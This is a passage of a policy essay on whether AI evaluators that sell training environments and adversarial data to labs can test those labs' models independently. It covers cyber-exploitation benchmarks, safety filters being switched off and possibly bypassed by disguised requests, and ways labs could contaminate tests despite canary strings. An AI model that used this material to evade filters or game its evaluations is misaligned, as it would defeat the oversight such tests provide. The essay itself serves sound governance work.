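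ExploitGym's co-authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The academic authors designed the benchmark, and the lab employees commented on the design, provided access to their models and helped run some of the experiments. Labs therefore have good access to such tasks without a supplier. An evaluator that stopped selling environments but kept publishing detailed benchmarks would still help labs train models. But Bugcrowd advertises hundreds of thousands of tasks, while CyberGym and ExploitGym have 2,405 between them, some based on the same flaws.

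### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Sellers of security environments can reply that faster progress is good if models find and fix flaws before criminals use them. There is evidence that this is happening. Normann and colleagues cite Mozilla's report that monthly security fixes in Firefox rose from 20 to 30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, mostly thanks to AI agents. Epoch AI counted serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations and found 262% more in May 2026 than the 2025 level.

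Better models may not explain all of that rise. Anthropic had offered selected organisations up to $100 million in free use of its models through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, so they could search for flaws much more than before. Other AI tools had already checked curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it.

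Finding flaws also doesn't make anyone safer until somebody fixes them. When Carlini and colleagues published their results in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Even a patch can help attackers, who study it to learn how to attack people who haven't installed it. One CyberGym setting tests this skill by giving the model the patch and asking it to trigger the original flaw.

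The main objection is that training a model for defence also improves its ability to attack. Carlini and colleagues write that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. They expect defenders to benefit more in the long run but warn that attackers could have the advantage at first if labs release such models carelessly.

The two skills don't always improve together, however. In March 2026 Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A supplier could therefore sell only detection and patching tasks, although Bugcrowd also sells tasks that train models to take control of a program. Leaving out exploitation tasks would hurt defenders, who use working attacks to decide which flaws are urgent. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms partly because it could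 build an attack to check whether a flaw was real.

Standard defences still help. Wang and colleagues ran ExploitGym with these defences off, then turned them on and repeated the tasks that models had solved. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21.

The defensive argument is fairly strong for environments that train models to find and patch flaws, especially if defenders get the resulting model first. It is weaker for attack training, because the supplier cannot control who the lab gives the finished model to.

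### Robustness training and earlier release

Products that make a model harder to misuse add no hacking skill, but they might lead a lab to release a dangerous model sooner. According to Cheng and colleagues, one of the main reasons Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners was the model's ability to develop attacks. A lab that trusted its safeguards might have released the model generally.

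With its default safety filters on, GPT-5.5 solved no ExploitGym tasks, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it had taken any action. It solved 120 tasks when OpenAI switched the filters off for approved researchers. Refusals learned in training had much less effect in the same study. GPT-5.4 refused only 36 of the 898 tasks with the filters off. If this pattern is general, attack data that improves filters would affect release decisions more than attack data that teaches the model to refuse.

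A model with better safeguards can still cause more harm if many more people have it. As an invented example, suppose a restricted release would attract ten serious attempts at misuse a month, all of which would succeed. A general release with good safeguards might attract 10,000 attempts, of which 0.5% would succeed, making 50 successes a month instead of ten. The result reverses if competition would have led the lab to make a general release anyway, without the safeguards, because they would then prevent 9,950 successful attempts a month.

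The ExploitGym result also comes from an easy test of the filters. Wang and colleagues used their default instructions and did not report trying to disguise the requests, though a determined attacker would disguise them. A lab that relied on such a result when releasing a model could find that disguised requests got past the filters much more often.

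## Rules and contract terms for keeping testing apart from training supply

The European Union defines an independent evaluator in the safety chapter of its voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory", meaning the developer that signed the code. It must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control, with suitable contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies in place.

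Neither the definition nor the code's appendix on external evaluations mentions other products that an evaluator sells to the developer. Whether a training contract disqualifies a firm therefore depends on what counts as financial dependence. A firm that gets 60% of its income from selling environments to one lab surely depends on that lab, but a firm that gets 5% could argue that it does not. A strict reading would also disqualify small evaluators that sell no training material but rely on testing fees from one or two labs. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

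### US laws and bills

California's Senate Bill 53, as signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to hire an evaluator, and it sets no conditions for an evaluator's independence. A lab can therefore use an evaluator that also sells it training environments, and still comply without mentioning those sales.

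In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a federal system for auditing large AI developers. The director of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Each large developer would have to retain one of these organisations and give it sufficient access, and the organisation would report its audits to CAISI, according to a bill summary quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. The quoted passage sets no limit on what else the organisation may sell to the developer, but licensing would let CAISI impose one by refusing licences to firms that supply training material to the labs they audit.

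IAPP's *A view from DC* adds that the audits would happen twice a year and that the draft would shield auditors from liability. Depending on its scope, that shield could make it less risky for an auditor to soften a report. Illinois's legislature had just passed its own third-party audit requirement, but the federal draft would restrict state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. States might then be unable to add stricter rules on evaluators.

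In July Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), whose full title includes "Independent Evaluation". Anthropic has circulated a different draft, which Hashim considers much weaker in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026). Anthropic's draft would let labs pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

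That condition would not affect training sales. A lab could pay a flat $300,000 for a test regardless of the results, then place its next $3 million order for environments with another firm if the results were unfavorable.

### Voluntary standards

The AI Evaluator Forum, which the non-profit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the standard to December 4, 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, counts twelve members of the forum and objects that many have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and former staff.

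AEF-1 requires that the developer did not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator disclosed potential conflicts of interest. Under this wording, an evaluator with a contract to supply training products to the developer would have to disclose it if it was a potential conflict, but could still do the evaluation unless the contract gave the developer financial control.

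The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed in September 2026. The letter calls for evaluators that have no "other significant commercial business" with the labs, but it doesn't define "significant" and applies only to embedded evaluators, who work inside labs.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author runs the research institute AVERI, recommends a regulator for auditors. It would be a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Standard contract terms would stop labs from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

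| | Payment | Conflicts of interest | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | the lab must not control the evaluator financially | the evaluator discloses them | Transluce, METR and SecureBio have used or adopted it |
| The Forum's letter | no payment may depend on the findings | no other significant business with the lab | over 100 people, signing as individuals |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | auditors should look urgently for ways to depend less on the labs they audit | compulsory disclosure, and waiting periods when staff change sides | a proposal by researchers at many organisations |

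In applying AEF-1, SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of a test, runs other tests without payment, and discloses which arrangement it used. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. Developers may identify confidential business information for SecureBio to remove from a report, but they cannot have unfavourable findings removed.

The standard's checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff concurrently work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this question misses recent jobs and pending offers. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR correctly answered "No" to the question. METR disclosed the job discussions itself, although the question did not require it. Other fields look further back. The scientific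 journal PNAS, for example, asks about interests from the previous 48 months. A rule on training sales would need a similar period. Otherwise, a firm could call itself independent a month after it finished delivering environments.

### Two models from finance

Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed, bars an accounting firm from selling eight kinds of service to a public company while auditing it. The list includes bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuing assets and running the company's internal audit, and the audit regulator can add to it. The firm may sell the company other services, such as tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them first. It may sell any service, including those on the list, to companies it does not audit.

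The rule for credit rating agencies is narrower. Since 2009, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has barred an agency from rating a company or security if the agency advised on how to structure it. The SEC adopted the rule in response to mortgage-backed bonds, where an agency could tell a bank how to earn a top rating and then award it.

An AI version of section 201 would bar a firm from selling environments, adversarial data or other material for updating a model's weights to any lab whose models it evaluates. The firm could still sell them to other labs. An AI version of the rating rule would bar a firm from evaluating any model that its material had helped to train. Bugcrowd could then test a customer's model if the customer had not used Bugcrowd's environments to train it.

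The first version would be easier to enforce, because a sale leaves an invoice. Under the second, only the lab would know whether it had used the firm's material in a particular model, or in an earlier model whose data or weights it reused. Neither version would automatically cover a leaderboard run by a data vendor that no lab has hired to evaluate anything, so the rule would have to cover published rankings as well.

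The SEC also bars a credit rating agency from issuing a rating requested by a client that provided 10% or more of the agency's revenue in the previous year. Under the same limit, an AI evaluator with equal-sized customers would need more than ten of them, and there are too few frontier labs for that. A rule for evaluators would therefore have to restrict what they sell to a lab rather than the share of their revenue that comes from it.

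Several products would be hard to classify.

| Product | Reason to allow an evaluator to sell it | Reason to forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| Rented cyber range | a lab can use it purely for testing | the lab can train a model on the same network |
| Red-teaming report with transcripts | the lab needs to see how its model failed | the transcripts are adversarial data |
| Filter that blocks attacks | it leaves the model's weights alone | the firm may later test a system that contains its own filter |
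| Advice on training | no tasks or data change hands | the firm helps to shape what it will test |

One solution is to treat a product as training supply if its licence lets the buyer use it to update a model's weights. An evaluator could then sell transcripts licensed for analysis only. But the lab could not train on those transcripts to fix the weaknesses they reveal, which may be the main reason it paid for the test.

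### Held-out tests

Technical safeguards mainly protect the score, and a ban on side sales mainly protects the evaluator's judgement. SecureBio keeps some tasks from everyone outside the organisation and regularly compares models' scores on them with scores on its other tasks. A model that does much better on the other tasks may have trained on those tasks. Small differences are hard to detect. If a model passes about half the tasks, it takes roughly 770 tasks in each set for a gap of five percentage points to be statistically significant.

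The comparison also fails if the lab has trained on similar tasks, such as variants the evaluator sold it, because both scores then rise together.

Vals AI, which ranks models on professional work, uses private tests. Its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, signed the AI Evaluator Forum letter in a personal capacity. None of these sources describes Vals AI as selling training material, so it appears to be only an evaluator.

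Even private questions usually reach the lab once testing begins, because the evaluator sends them to a model running on the lab's servers. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* forbids developers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external test runs without the evaluator's express permission. This protection is valuable because it covers successful rollouts as well as questions, but an evaluator has little chance of noticing if a lab ignores it.

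### Bans on training with test data

SecureBio forbids companies to train on any part of its evaluations. When it runs a private test for a developer, it also withholds the solutions and scoring information, and it reports only overall figures so that the developer cannot work on particular tasks. These measures make breaking the ban less useful, but they also give an honest lab less information about what to fix.

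A good ban covers graders and test records as well as questions. It also covers choosing between versions of a model, whereas OpenAI's spoken promise about FrontierMath covered only training. A written term could say: "The developer will not use the evaluator's tasks, graders or test records, or anything derived from them, to train a model or to choose between versions of one."

Someone would still have to check for contamination. The finished model may show no trace of it, so the contract could let an agreed third party search the lab's training data, though the search would miss many test tasks that had been rewritten.

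### Marker strings

A marker string, also called a canary string, is a long random sequence of characters that an evaluator puts in its test files. A lab can search its training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. An outsider can also give a finished model the start of the string and ask for the rest. If the rest is 32 random characters, each with 16 possible values, the chance of guessing it is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸, so a model that completes the string has almost certainly trained on a marked file.

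If a model can't complete the marker string, that proves very little about whether it was trained on the test tasks. Someone may have copied the tasks without the marker, or rewritten them. Reinforcement learning also adjusts the weights according to the words the model writes, not the files it reads, so a model could practise in a marked environment thousands of times without learning to recite the marker.

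Markers could be more useful on the products that a firm sells. If Bugcrowd put a different string in each batch of environments, a lab could search its records and report which batches it had used for a given model. The lab would still have to report honestly, but it could no longer claim to have lost track of which batches it used.

### Separate teams

A firm can assign testing and the sale of training products to different staff, with separate managers, files and bonuses. The SEC similarly bars rating agency staff who help decide ratings from taking part in sales. Separation shields individual testers from pressure, but both teams still have the same owners. Separate subsidiaries did not prevent the bias at the Indian rating agencies.

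Testing and training supply are also hard to separate in a company as small as Halluminate or Irregular. Testers who own shares in the firm gain from its training sales even if they work on a separate team.

Testers need to know what the lab bought so they can report separate results for familiar and new tasks, but they can resist commercial pressure better if they don't know how much the lab spent. A compliance officer could resolve this by comparing the test with the firm's past deliveries and telling the testers only which tasks overlap.

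### Third-party custody of tests

A custodian is an organisation that holds the test and controls who sees it. Technology can do part of this job. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see. The two sides inspected code with agreed parts hidden and used hardware attestation, in which a chip certifies what software it is running. AVERI still had to trust Google at some points, and the pilot could not verify everything.

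Even when test questions are hidden, their author can still sell similar ones. A custodian could reduce this problem by holding a copy of the author's training products along with the questions, and searching for overlap before each test. Government institutes could do this without a commercial interest in the result. UK AISI and CAISI already receive the full dataset from Gray Swan's prompt injection competition.

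### A different evaluator for each function

A lab can also buy training material from one firm and have another test the model. This removes the direct financial conflict of interest and much of the overlap between test and training material. It works best if the testing firm agrees not to bid for the lab's training work for a year or two, since the hope of a future contract can also influence a report.

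The second firm may have ties to a competitor. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds but would not bar the arrangement because of it. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for their medical guideline panels. A member with ties to a competing company may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

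Labs would also still choose and pay their testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that labs pay into a common fund. Either could reduce a lab's control over the testing fee, but the lab could still buy $3 million of environments from the evaluator unless the fund barred such sales as a condition of payment.

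### A five-line disclosure for system cards

Readers of evaluations rarely get enough information to judge these conflicts. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined existing reports and found that most left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the type of access the evaluator had. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, includes potential conflicts in the minimum information that evaluators should report.

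A system card could cover the essentials in five lines. The table applies them to Gray Swan's tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, using the public facts about the two companies discussed earlier.

| Line | What to disclose | Mythos Preview tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | who paid for the test, and whether the result could affect the payment | **blank** |
| Other sales | what else the evaluator sold the lab in the past two years, and the lab's share of its revenue | Anthropic had sponsored a Gray Swan competition and is a named user of its platform; training products and revenue share: **blank** |
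| Shared data | which of the evaluator's tasks, attacks or graders the lab used in training | Anthropic was entitled to records of attacks on its own models in an earlier competition; use in training: **blank** |
| Ownership ties | stakes held by the lab, its rivals or their staff, and any job offers | **blank** |
| Right to publish | whether the evaluator may publish without the lab's approval, and what the lab removed | Gray Swan publishes other scores on its own website; terms for these tests: **blank** |

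A blank here means the information isn't public, and it is not a sign of wrongdoing. Gray Swan or Anthropic could fill in most of the blanks in a few minutes, although confidentiality terms might require both to agree. They could give revenue as a range, such as "10% to 25%", to keep prices confidential. Anthropic would have to sign the third line, because only it can say what it trained on.

Disclosure statements can be very short. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), a Fortune article in which the head of an audit firm criticised a White House agreement on AI, includes one sentence disclosing that the firm provides the services the article discusses. Disclosure does not remove the incentive, but it would let outsiders compare evaluators with and without side contracts, as Baghai and Becker did for rating agencies.

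### What separation would cost

A ban would leave fewer qualified testers, and how many fewer depends on its scope. In an invented example, ten firms can run a difficult hacking test, six of them also sell training material, and each of those six supplies three of the five leading labs. The average lab then buys from 3.6 of the sellers. A ban on testing one's own customers would leave that lab about six firms to choose from, while a ban on testing by any firm that sells training material would leave four.

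The shortage of independent evaluators could defeat the purpose of Europe's independence rule. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lets a developer go without an independent evaluator if it cannot find a qualified one. The developer must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty. If the AI Office decided that a firm making any training sale was no longer independent, some models might get no external test, which would probably be worse than a test by a firm that fully disclosed its conflict of interest.

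Higher prices are a weaker objection when the customer is a frontier lab. Suppose an evaluator that lost its training income had to double its fee from $300,000 to $600,000 per test. A lab buying ten tests a year would pay $3 million more, which is 0.3% of the $1 billion that SemiAnalysis estimates each frontier lab spends annually on human-made training data. The increase would hurt small developers much more, but a pooled fund could spare them part of it.

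Losing suppliers' expertise is a more serious drawback, but they could still contribute without controlling the result. A supplier could show an independent evaluator the tricks it had seen, or submit tasks for the evaluator to check and run. It would have to say which of those tasks it had also sold. The evaluator would choose the final test, count the successes and write the report.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. Licensing a lab's own training supplier as its independent auditor would be a clear example. The case for a ban is therefore strongest for legally required audits and tests that decide whether a lab may release a model. The ban need only stop firms from supplying the lab they are testing. For ordinary benchmarks and product comparisons,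 the five-line disclosure would cost much less and might be enough.
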